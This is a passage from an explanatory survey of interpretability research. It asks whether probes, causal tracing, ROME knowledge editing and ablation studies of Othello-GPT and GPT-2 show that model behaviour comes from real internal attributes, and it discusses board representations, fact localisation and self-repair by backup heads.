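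Li and colleagues trained one version of the network on about 112,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. On games it had not seen, the random-games version's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when they removed every training game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of the game tree.

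Probes are small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. To test whether the network represents the board, researchers trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer. A non-linear probe with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer of the version trained on random games, but about 25% wrong on an untrained network.

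*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) questions this result because a non-linear probe might itself work out the board from a record of the moves. The comparison with the untrained network partly answers this concern. An untrained network's activations also carry information about the moves, but the same kind of probe recovered the board from them much less accurately. Even if a probe recovered the board perfectly, though, that wouldn't show that the network uses this information.

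### Changing one square

Li and colleagues therefore changed the board inside the network and watched its predictions:

1. They gave the network part of a game and chose one square to alter, for example from white to black.
2. Partway through the network, they adjusted the activation at the latest move until the probe reported the altered board.
3. They let the next layer run, adjusted its output in the same way, and continued to the last layer.
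4. They took the network's top N predictions, where N is the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted errors: illegal moves included plus legal moves left out.

The adjustment in the second step is

new activation = old activation − α × gradient of the probe's error

where the probe's error measures how far its report is from the altered board, and α sets the size of the step.

In 1,000 cases where legal play could have produced the altered board, the network's predictions, judged against that board, averaged 0.12 errors with the intervention and 2.68 without it. Each illegal move in the list takes the place of a legal one, so each mistake counts as two errors, and an average of 0.12 means about one wrong move in 17 positions. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could have led to the altered board, the averages were 0.06 errors with the intervention and 2.59 without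 it.

The impossible boards matter because the network can't have learned suitable answers to them from its training games. But they may require activations that no real game would produce. Later experiments differ on whether to use such boards. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) rejects boards with disconnected groups of discs, which play can't produce, and uses only edits that change the set of legal moves. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) keeps boards that may be unreachable.

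Li and colleagues trained the probe only to read boards, and they adjusted the activations only to change the probe's output. Neither step selected for particular moves, so the network's moves could have been wrong for the edited board. Distributed alignment search trains a direction to produce a chosen output, so a change in that output is weaker evidence. Li and colleagues' edits could still have worked through a normally dormant pathway, but that pathway would have to give the right legal moves for nearly all of 2,000 different edits.

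The effects were also selective. Li and colleagues altered each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of the network's preferred move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares with large effects were almost always those that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares also mattered, as one would expect if it had learned to imitate players trying to win.

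The intervention had to cover several layers because the network partly undid it. In one case that Li and colleagues show, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's original colour, and the change lasted only after further edits. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the residual stream to scratch paper on which several layers write parts of the board while others are already using them. A researcher who edited only one layer might have wrongly concluded that the board representation did not affect the moves.

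### Squares coded as "mine" or "theirs"

The failure of the linear probes depended on how Li and colleagues had labelled the squares. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move. With the labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty", a linear probe on the same network classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer, whereas linear probes using "black", "white" and "empty" never did better than about 75%.

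The new labels suit the task, since the rules are the same for both players and only the ownership of the discs matters. They also explain why the linear probes had failed. A black disc is "mine" when Black is about to move and "theirs" when White is. To recover the disc's colour, a probe must therefore read the same direction in opposite ways on alternate turns. A linear probe can't do this because it can only add up activations, but a non-linear probe can.

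This made the intervention much simpler. Instead of repeatedly calculating gradients, Nanda and colleagues steered the network by adding one fixed direction to the residual stream at each layer. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the mover's own, they added the "mine" direction for that square. This left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, which left 0.02 errors instead of 2.73.

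The linear result also answers most of the worry that the probe, rather than the network, computes the board. The map is simple, it works on games it was not trained on, and a linear probe on an untrained network reached only 37% accuracy. Nanda and colleagues chose the labels after the data had been seen, but the interventions tested them in a new way. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reported results similar to the full-sized network's in a much smaller one, with four layers and one attention head per layer.

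### Many local rules

Researchers who analysed Othello-GPT in 2024 concluded that it probably computes the state of the board by combining many rules, each concerned with a small part of the board. It can't update one board after every move, as a person following the game would, because it has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves. One neuron, for example, responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It then shifts the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is sometimes wrong, because B4 or C4 may be "mine", and later layers have to correct it. The network does not reuse this rule elsewhere on the board.

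Other neurons respond to board arrangements that make a particular move legal. Deleting such a neuron in the middle and later layers lowered the probability of its move by 1.5% on average and changed the probability of other moves by only 0.03%. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating its representation of the board and then using it to predict legal moves.

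The causal account doesn't require an attribute to arise from an elegant algorithm, although some researchers take the local rules as evidence against a coherent world model. A clerk can keep accurate records by following a hundred clumsy rules. A comment on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* suggests that such rules may be close to the best that a transformer of this kind can do.

A more serious problem is that the network may not always need its board representation to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often settled on the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probe could read the whole board correctly. When few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, a simpler rule may be enough. Yet editing the board representation still worked in the second half of the game, with 0.11 errors compared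 with 1.99 without the edit. The representation therefore affects late moves too, but probably doesn't determine them alone.

### Does the network track whole positions?

A high rate of legal moves can be poor evidence that a network tracks the board position. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. With 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without using any information about the board.

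Two stricter tests compare the continuations that the network allows after two different sequences of moves. In the compression test, the sequences lead to the same position, so the network should allow the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, they lead to different positions, and the network should identify continuations that are legal after one sequence but not the other. Precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are correct, and recall is the share of the true distinctions that it makes.

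Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to both versions of Othello-GPT and to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. A perfect model would score 1.00 throughout:

| Training data | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
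| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The Manhattan networks show how misleading an accurate probe can be. Almost all the turns they predicted were legal, and a linear probe identified the current intersection at least 91% of the time. But when Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of the shortest-route network's turns with other legal ones, only 8% of its routes remained valid.

The random-games version of Othello-GPT passed the same kind of test. With 10% of its moves replaced at random, it still completed 97% of games legally, while the championship version completed 5%. Some of the championship version's low scores may be due to its training. It learned to predict good moves, so it may give a legal but bad move less than the 1% probability that the tests require. That doesn't explain the illegal moves it made after some of its moves were replaced. The strong evidence for a board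 representation therefore concerns the random-games version.

In a second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks use the board when they learn something new. They trained their own Othello transformer and then gave it 100 small tasks. For each task, they labelled positions 0 or 1 at random, giving the same label to every sequence that led to the same board. After 100 examples, the network labelled other sequences. It scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for treating different boards differently, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer with no previous Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the same measures.

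The trained network was especially likely to confuse different boards that allowed the same moves. It scored 0.46 on these, compared with 0.63 on boards that allowed different moves. Vafa and colleagues infer that networks tend to recover just enough of the board to work out the legal moves.

This challenges the interventions less directly than it may seem. A network that represents the board square by square would tend to treat two boards that differ in a few squares as similar, and random labels penalise it for doing so. Boards with the same legal moves may also be more alike in other ways. Training on Othello also helped with tasks that depend on the board in a more regular way. It raised accuracy at judging which colour had more discs from 75% to 96%, even though a list of legal moves doesn't contain that information.

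The same study found a clearer failure in physics. A transformer predicted the orbits of simulated planets almost perfectly, but when the researchers trained it further to predict gravitational forces, its answers implied a different and nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) has since examined why it failed.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) defend the idea that networks learn the Othello board in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and report that the models learned very similar board features, which they could match to the real board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples. This makes it less likely that the representation is peculiar to one network, but the similarity is not evidence that each network uses these features to choose moves.

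### A momentary state, not a lasting trait

The version trained on random games meets both conditions of the causal account unusually well. The attribute is the network's representation of the current board. It exists in the sense that a simple probe can read it, and researchers can compare the reading with the true position. Changing the representation changes the predicted moves in the way the rules require, so legal-move predictions are a valid test of it. The test is more sensitive to some parts of the board than others, because a mistake about a disc that affects no legal move leaves the score unchanged. As with the balance-scale task, a tester would need to choose positions where the possible mistakes lead to different answers.

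The network's board representation is an attribute that lasts only until the next move. Psychologists would call it a state, like how anxious someone feels just before an exam, rather than a trait, like how anxious that person tends to be. It changes from item to item while the network's weights stay fixed, and the interventions show that these changes cause changes in the answers.

Most benchmarks are supposed to measure something more like a trait, such as skill at Othello, which would explain why one network regularly outperforms another. Editing a square can't show that such a trait exists. The version trained on random games did not learn to play well, since nothing in its training rewarded winning. A more suitable trait would be the ability to track the board, which depends on the weights. To show that this ability causes scores, researchers would have to change it and see whether the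 network's scores changed across many games.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares an ordinary Othello network with a "myopic" one, whose training did not encourage it to store information for later predictions. The myopic network represented the board much less accurately and predicted moves less well. However, its training was much less stable, which could have weakened its predictions in other ways.

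## Stored facts in GPT models, traced and rewritten

Factual knowledge looks more like a lasting trait than a board position does. A language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" will probably do so again tomorrow, because its weights stay the same. The obvious explanation is that the weights store the fact and the stored fact causes the answer. If so, the prompt is a valid test of whether the model has stored the fact. Researchers have tested this explanation by looking for where a model stores a fact and trying to rewrite it.

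### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched for stored facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers. They treated a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Space Needle", "is in" and "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that uses noise instead of a second prompt:

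1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown", record the probability of "Seattle", and save every hidden state (the residual stream at one token after one layer).
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer. The model has now lost much of the information about the subject, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one hidden state to its saved value and let the later layers continue from there.
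4. Measure how much of the probability comes back, and do the same for every other token and layer.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a state near the end of the network, at the last token of the prompt, had a large effect, as expected, because the model's answer is computed from that position. The effect also peaked in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, where restoring a single state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average. MLP outputs accounted for up to 6.6 points at this token and attention for only 1.6.

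Restoring the state might only give the model back the identity of the landmark. To see what the MLPs add, Meng and colleagues restored a state but held the MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers mostly kept it. The answer therefore depends on something the middle MLPs do to the subject's representation. Meng and colleagues think these MLPs look up the subject's properties, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. However, the MLPs might only be combining the pieces of the name into a recognisable subject, which the model would need to do for any question about the Space Needle.

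### Rewriting an association

Meng and colleagues tested their explanation by changing selected weights in a model to make it give a new answer about a chosen fact. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes the second weight matrix, W, in one MLP. W turns a vector k into a vector v = Wk. ROME treats k as a key that identifies the subject and v as a value that contains the subject's properties.

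To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researcher first finds its key, k\*, by averaging the MLP's activations at the end of the name over a set of short texts. The researcher then searches for a value, v\*, that makes the model answer "Paris" while barely changing how it continues "The Space Needle is a". The last step is to change the matrix:

W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

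C summarises how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying W_new by k\* gives exactly v\*. Any other key k receives only a fraction of the same change:

fraction = ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The fraction is 1 for the edited key and should be close to 0 for most unrelated subjects. A paraphrase that still uses the name "Space Needle" produces nearly the same key, so it receives nearly the whole change. Another Seattle landmark may have a fairly similar key, so the edited model could place it in Paris too.

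The researcher chooses v\* to produce the new answer, so getting that answer on the edited prompt proves little. A better test uses the kind of prediction that Cronbach and Meehl derived from a construct. If the edit changes the model's knowledge of where the Space Needle is, it should also change the model's answers to paraphrases of the prompt and to questions about what follows from the new location, without changing its answers about other facts.

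Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements, to test whether an edit carries over to paraphrases and leaves neighbouring facts unchanged. Neighbouring facts are about similar subjects with the same original answer, such as other things in Seattle. The table shows the percentage of cases in which GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer a higher probability than the alternative. The desired answer is the new one in the first two columns and the original one in the third.

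| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND (a second network computes the weight changes) | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Only ROME did well on both paraphrases and neighbouring facts. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model generated text saying he was known for inventing the first vaccine, but it still gave the physicist Robert Millikan's field as astronomy. Edits also worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, where causal tracing had found the second peak. This selectivity seemed to confirm that tracing had found where the model stores facts.

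### Consequences that don't follow

ROME edits a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues report that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. A person who learned that the Space Needle had moved would normally change both beliefs.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested such consequences systematically. They counted only edits that succeeded on the direct question, and asked only follow-up questions for which the model had stated the relevant facts correctly before the edit. The table shows accuracy for GPT-2 XL, with examples for an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling. MEMIT extends ROME by spreading the change over several layers.

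| What should happen | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prince's mother stays the same | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |
| Prince becomes the new person's sibling | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| The profession of Prince's sibling becomes that of the new person | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| The sibling of the founder of Prince's record label becomes the new person | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |

The first row is as damaging as the others. It covers other facts about the same subject, which the edit should not have changed. CounterFact's neighbouring facts concern different subjects, so they don't reveal this damage. Edits did carry over to other names for the subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson", with at least 86.8% accuracy in every setting.

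Cohen and colleagues also left the weights alone and stated the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this beat ROME by 29 percentage points on average. The model could draw many consequences from the prompt that it missed when ROME had written the fact into the weights, so its failures after ROME's edits were not simply due to poor reasoning from one fact to another. ROME did better in larger models, so these failures may shrink with scale.

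### Tracing does not predict where to edit

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, questioned the other part of the evidence, the match between tracing and editing. Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. Both averages can peak in the middle layers even if tracing a particular fact doesn't show where to edit it.

Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, could complete correctly. They traced each fact by restoring the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time, and calculated the share of the lost probability that came back. They then edited the same fact with ROME at each of several layers, starting from the original model each time, and measured success as

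rewrite score = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

where both probabilities are those of the new, false answer. If editing works by replacing the stored fact, it should work best at the layers where tracing finds that fact.

The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, which ROME normally edits in GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. Tracing located many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, but editing within that range still changed them.

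Hase and colleagues also used regression to see how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explained. The choice of layer explained 94.7%, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8%.

These figures partly reflect a ceiling effect. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. But scores on paraphrases varied much more, and the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of that variation. Adding the tracing effect raised this to just 30.3%.

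Inserting a false answer might also be the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four others:

- restoring the answer the model gave when the subject was noisy
- erasing the true answer
- strengthening the true answer
- forcing the model to give the true answer despite the noise

They used ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning for each kind of edit, including the original one. The choice of layer explained some of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results explained at most 3.2 percentage points more. The largest increase was for the edit that forces the model to give the true answer despite noise, which is the edit most similar to tracing. The main result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when they located facts by setting activations to zero.

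### Three explanations of the mismatch

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing shows where the model carries information about the answer during a run, while editing shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. On this view, both methods can be sound, but a successful edit does not confirm what tracing found.

Another possibility is that facts are spread over many layers, so that editing almost any layer changes part of the stored fact. But tracing was no better at predicting editing success for the 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers, where it raised the explained variation only from 92.7% to 92.9%. Hase and colleagues suggest a weaker version, in which many layers could store a fact but only some happen to do so. They note that this would be surprising, because swapping a transformer's layers usually does great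 damage.

The edit might also override the fact without altering it. A strong enough signal for "Paris" in the residual stream could outweigh "Seattle" while the original association stays in the weights. The edit's success would then be better evidence of the new signal's strength than of the old fact's location. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, give this possibility some support. They searched for the best possible edits to a model's internal representations and found that edits at random locations could work as well as training the whole model.

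If edits only override facts, the old answer should sometimes come back when the question is asked in another form. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited 1,000 facts in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and then asked the model to choose between the old and new answers in a list. After editing with RLEdit, the model wrote the new answer 72.5% of the time but chose it from the list only 41.9% of the time. The unedited model chose it 33.7% of the time. UltraEdit showed a similar gap. With AlphaEdit, the rates were 78.0% for writing and 79.4% for choosing, so a successful edit can show up in the list format. However, AlphaEdit lowered the model's scores on general benchmarks, and more edits lowered them further.

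ROME edits probably override some associations and damage others. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 questions that LLaMA answered wrongly after ROME edits. It gave the original answer to only 20.5% of them, said something like "unknown" to 45%, and gave another wrong or irrelevant answer to 34.5%. If the edits had only overridden facts and left them intact, LLaMA should have given the original answer more often, although for some questions that answer may still have been correct and so couldn't appear among the errors.

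### Realistic answers and many edits

High editing scores also depended on how researchers tested the edits. Yang, Sun and colleagues (*The Mirage of Model Editing*, 2025) edited models to correct their mistakes on ordinary question-answering datasets, then let the models answer freely. In Llama-2-7b-chat, six methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with the roughly 96% that researchers usually reported. ROME succeeded 58.5% of the time.

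Earlier tests had helped the models in two ways. They used teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier tokens before the model predicts each new one. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the model may only need to add the surname after reading "Wilhelm Conrad". The tests also cut off each response at the length of the correct answer. One edited model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", but such a test would have scored only "April 1st" and counted it as correct.

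Cutting off the models' responses made the most difference. In Llama-3-8b, without instructions in the prompt, ROME's success rate was 95.4% when Yang and colleagues cut off the responses and 47.8% when they let the model finish. Some of this drop reflects a failure to stop rather than missing knowledge, since some models gave the right name and then repeated it. But others went on to contradict themselves, and a test of knowledge should detect that.

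Making many edits in succession does much more damage. After 1,000 edits, ROME's success rate was about 0.1% in each of the three models that Yang and colleagues tested, and the models answered at most 2.8% of unrelated questions correctly. ROME was designed to edit one fact at a time, but newer methods also deteriorate. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every method tested on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eventually declined.

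The usual checks can miss this damage. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from*, ran five combinations of model and editing method through 1,000 successive edits. Three fell to chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects, even though they still gave the new answer to every edited question and unrelated facts appeared unaffected.

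Another combination, a cautious form of fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, left the MMLU score unchanged. Anand then gave the model passages that contradicted facts the edits had not targeted, and measured how strongly it preferred its own answer to the passage's. The spread of these preferences across facts fell by 36%. Anand interprets this as a loss of the ability to judge which documents to believe. An edit's effect can therefore look selective simply because the researcher did not test the ability it damaged.

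### An answer to a prompt, or knowledge of a fact

The evidence supports the claim that particular components carry the answer to a prompt. Restoring a state at the end of the subject's name recovers much of the correct answer's lost probability, and editing an MLP that acts there can change the answer, even when the question is reworded. This evidence does not show that the MLP originally stored the fact, because edits elsewhere work about as well.

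The evidence gives much less support to the claim that a single attribute of the model, knowledge of where the Space Needle is, produces all the answers that such knowledge should produce. If it did, an edit that cleanly changed this attribute should also change the answers to reversed questions and to questions about consequences. Usually those answers don't all change. The model may instead have learned a separate association from each kind of sentence in its training data. It would then answer all these questions correctly before the edit, even though the answers had no common cause, much as symptoms can occur together without an underlying disorder.

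A failed edit can't establish this, because the edit may be too crude to change the attribute. Requiring every consequence to follow would also be unfair, since people often fail to notice what their beliefs imply. But LLaMA got many more of the consequences right when the prompt contained the new fact, so an inability to reason can't explain all the failures.

Current evidence best supports treating a direct question about the Space Needle as a test of a narrow attribute, the association from the landmark's name to its city. A tester who wants to claim that it measures more should also ask reversed questions and questions about consequences, and would need to find an intervention that changes all of these answers together without damaging other facts.

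## Name completion in GPT-2, and how the network offsets damage

A successful edit changes a model's answer, even if it leaves open where the model stored the fact. In ablation, by contrast, researchers often remove a component that seems important and the score hardly changes. A sentence-completion task in GPT-2 Small shows why the component can still have helped to produce the original score.

### A circuit for completing names

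GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out which attention heads are responsible. They generated sentences of this kind from 15 templates and measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

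A reader could solve the task by finding all the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues identified a circuit, a part of the network responsible for a particular behaviour, that does roughly this. It contains 26 of the network's 144 heads, in seven classes:

| Class of heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
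| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", look back to the first and record its position |
| Induction heads | Supply the same information, using what the previous token heads copied |
| S-inhibition heads | Bring this information to the end of the prompt and turn the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject (S) |
| Name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
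| Backup name mover heads | Take over from the name movers when those are missing |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the answer. They used path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes. This let them see, for example, which earlier heads direct the name movers' attention. The replacement values came from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. They also checked that the name movers copy names. When they passed a name through these heads' weights, it was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

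Knowing the response process helps a tester choose items, as it did with the balance-scale task. If the model relies on repetition, it should make more errors when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues therefore inserted a sentence that mentioned Mary again before John gave her anything. The model then favoured "John" 23.4% of the time. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, it did so only 0.4% of the time, so the extra length did not cause the errors. A test containing only the original sentences would overstate how well the model identifies who receives the drink.

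### Heads that take over

Wang and colleagues then removed all the name movers at once by mean ablation, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching on the damaged network, they found other heads writing the name to the output and labelled the eight most influential "backup name movers". Before the ablation, four of these heads had resembled name movers, two had attended equally to both names, one had mostly copied the first "John", and one had seemed to follow the subjects of clauses.

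Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran their own version of the experiment in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three name movers changed a logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28, or 11%. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, so ablating them separately would have greatly understated their combined effect.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups resulted from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend too heavily on any of them. Later researchers found similar behaviour in a model trained without dropout, and found a way to measure it.

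### Direct and total effects

The direct effect of a component is what its own output adds to the answer's logit. A researcher isolates it by ablating the component while holding everything later in the network at its original value. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, which is the change in the logit when later components can also change.

Suppose a head adds 2.0 to a logit difference of 3.5. If nothing else changed, ablating the head would leave 1.5. If the researcher instead observes 2.9, other parts of the network have restored 1.4:

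share restored = (observed − expected) / direct effect = (2.9 − 1.5) / 2.0 = 0.7

The total effect is 3.5 − 2.9 = 0.6, less than a third of the direct effect. For other components, such as the S-inhibition heads, the total effect is larger than the direct effect. These heads add little to either name's logit directly, but the name movers depend on them.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared the two effects in a 7-billion-weight model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, and recorded how much each later layer's direct effect changed. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute much more. They named the effect after the mythical Hydra,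 which grew new heads to replace lost ones.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads instead of whole layers. They tested several model families, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, on ordinary text instead of prompts chosen for one task. For each head, they looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The networks offset part of the loss for many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes removing a head raised the correct token's logit. Because the amount varies, researchers can't recover direct effects by multiplying total effects by a constant.

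### Where the repair comes from

Some of the repair is a side effect of arithmetic. Before a transformer converts the residual stream into logits, a step called layer normalisation divides it by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it,

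new logit = (S / S′) × (old logit − direct effect)

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S / S′ is 1.02. The new logit is 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79, a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no later head or MLP has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they consider this figure rough. The rescaling matters less for a difference between two logits. In the earlier example, the same ratio would raise the remaining 1.5 only to 1.53.

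Repair also occurs when a later component normally counteracts the one the researcher removes. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, deleting the head removes both contributions and the logit falls by only 0.3. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers tended to lower the logit of the model's most likely token, and lowered it less when the attention layer that promoted the token was missing. Rushing and Nanda traced much of this to a few neurons at a time. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per MLP layer, a single neuron often offset 10% of the direct effect of the head they removed. The neurons responsible varied between prompts.

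Finally, a later head may do the damaged head's work. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can often perform the same task, and that the first to do so also signals that the task is complete. When they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backups began to move names too. But not every task seems to have such spare heads. According to Rushing and Nanda, the network does not appear to compensate for damage to induction heads.

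It is tempting to think of the backups as spare parts that switch on after damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most apparent repair comes from components that were already opposing the removed signal. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then weakened the signal from these neurons in steps. A spare part should stay inactive until the signal falls below some level, whereas a component that constantly opposes the signal should change in proportion to it:

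contribution = a + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the normal run, 0 when the signal is missing, and −1 when it is reversed. For example, if a is 0.4 and γ is −0.6, the component contributes −0.2 normally and 0.4 when the signal is missing. A researcher who compared only these two states might think the damage had switched on a backup.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later neurons and directions and found that 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights, with a negative γ. In GPT-2 Small's name-completion circuit, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach also followed a straight line, all with negative slopes. Ahmad and colleagues chose the components in the four larger models by which words they promote or suppress, so the proportion of counterweights may differ among other components. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the repair they examined,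 perhaps partly because they measured a difference between logits.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that opposition is not the whole explanation. In Pythia-410M, removing ten heads one at a time steadily reduced the suppression from later heads until almost none was left, while the backup heads' contribution grew. But when the experimenters blocked only the direct input from the removed heads to selected later heads, the backups did not respond as they had to full ablation, so their response must depend on other routes through the network.

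Layers also oppose one another in some undamaged networks. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, many layers partly reverse what the previous layer wrote. When they removed the previous layer's contribution, the next layer sometimes pushed in the same direction as the contribution they had removed. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so the pattern can't explain its backup name movers. In other models, some apparent repair may be part of this ordinary correction between layers.

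Recovery after a brain lesion only loosely resembles the way a network offsets an ablation. People who lose their speech after a stroke often regain some of it over weeks or months, as the brain heals and reorganises and they practise. A network offsets an ablation within the same run, with its remaining weights unchanged. Further training after the damage would be a closer parallel. In both brains and networks, good performance after damage does not show that the damaged part had been idle.

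### What small and large drops leave open

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains the problem with a standard example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Both rocks hit it at the same moment, and either alone would have broken it. In such a case of overdetermination, a researcher who removed one cause at a time would find no cause, because the bottle would still break each time.

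Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if she had missed. Philosophers call this preemption, and Mueller places the backup heads in this category. Preemption is easier to discover than overdetermination, because removing the first cause exposes the second. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet found true overdetermination in a large language model. Components that work in parallel usually add to one another's effects, so removing any of them makes a measurable difference.

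A small drop therefore doesn't show that a component plays no causal role, although McGrath and colleagues note that the repair is usually incomplete, so ablation still gives some signal. When other heads make up for the loss, the unchanged score may be correct. Suppose the attribute is the ability to pick out the name that isn't repeated. A network that can still do this with other heads has kept the ability, so a valid test should give it nearly the same score. The ablation has changed which parts realise the attribute but has left the attribute mostly intact. Because the causal account requires variation in the attribute, the result counts neither for nor against the test's validity.

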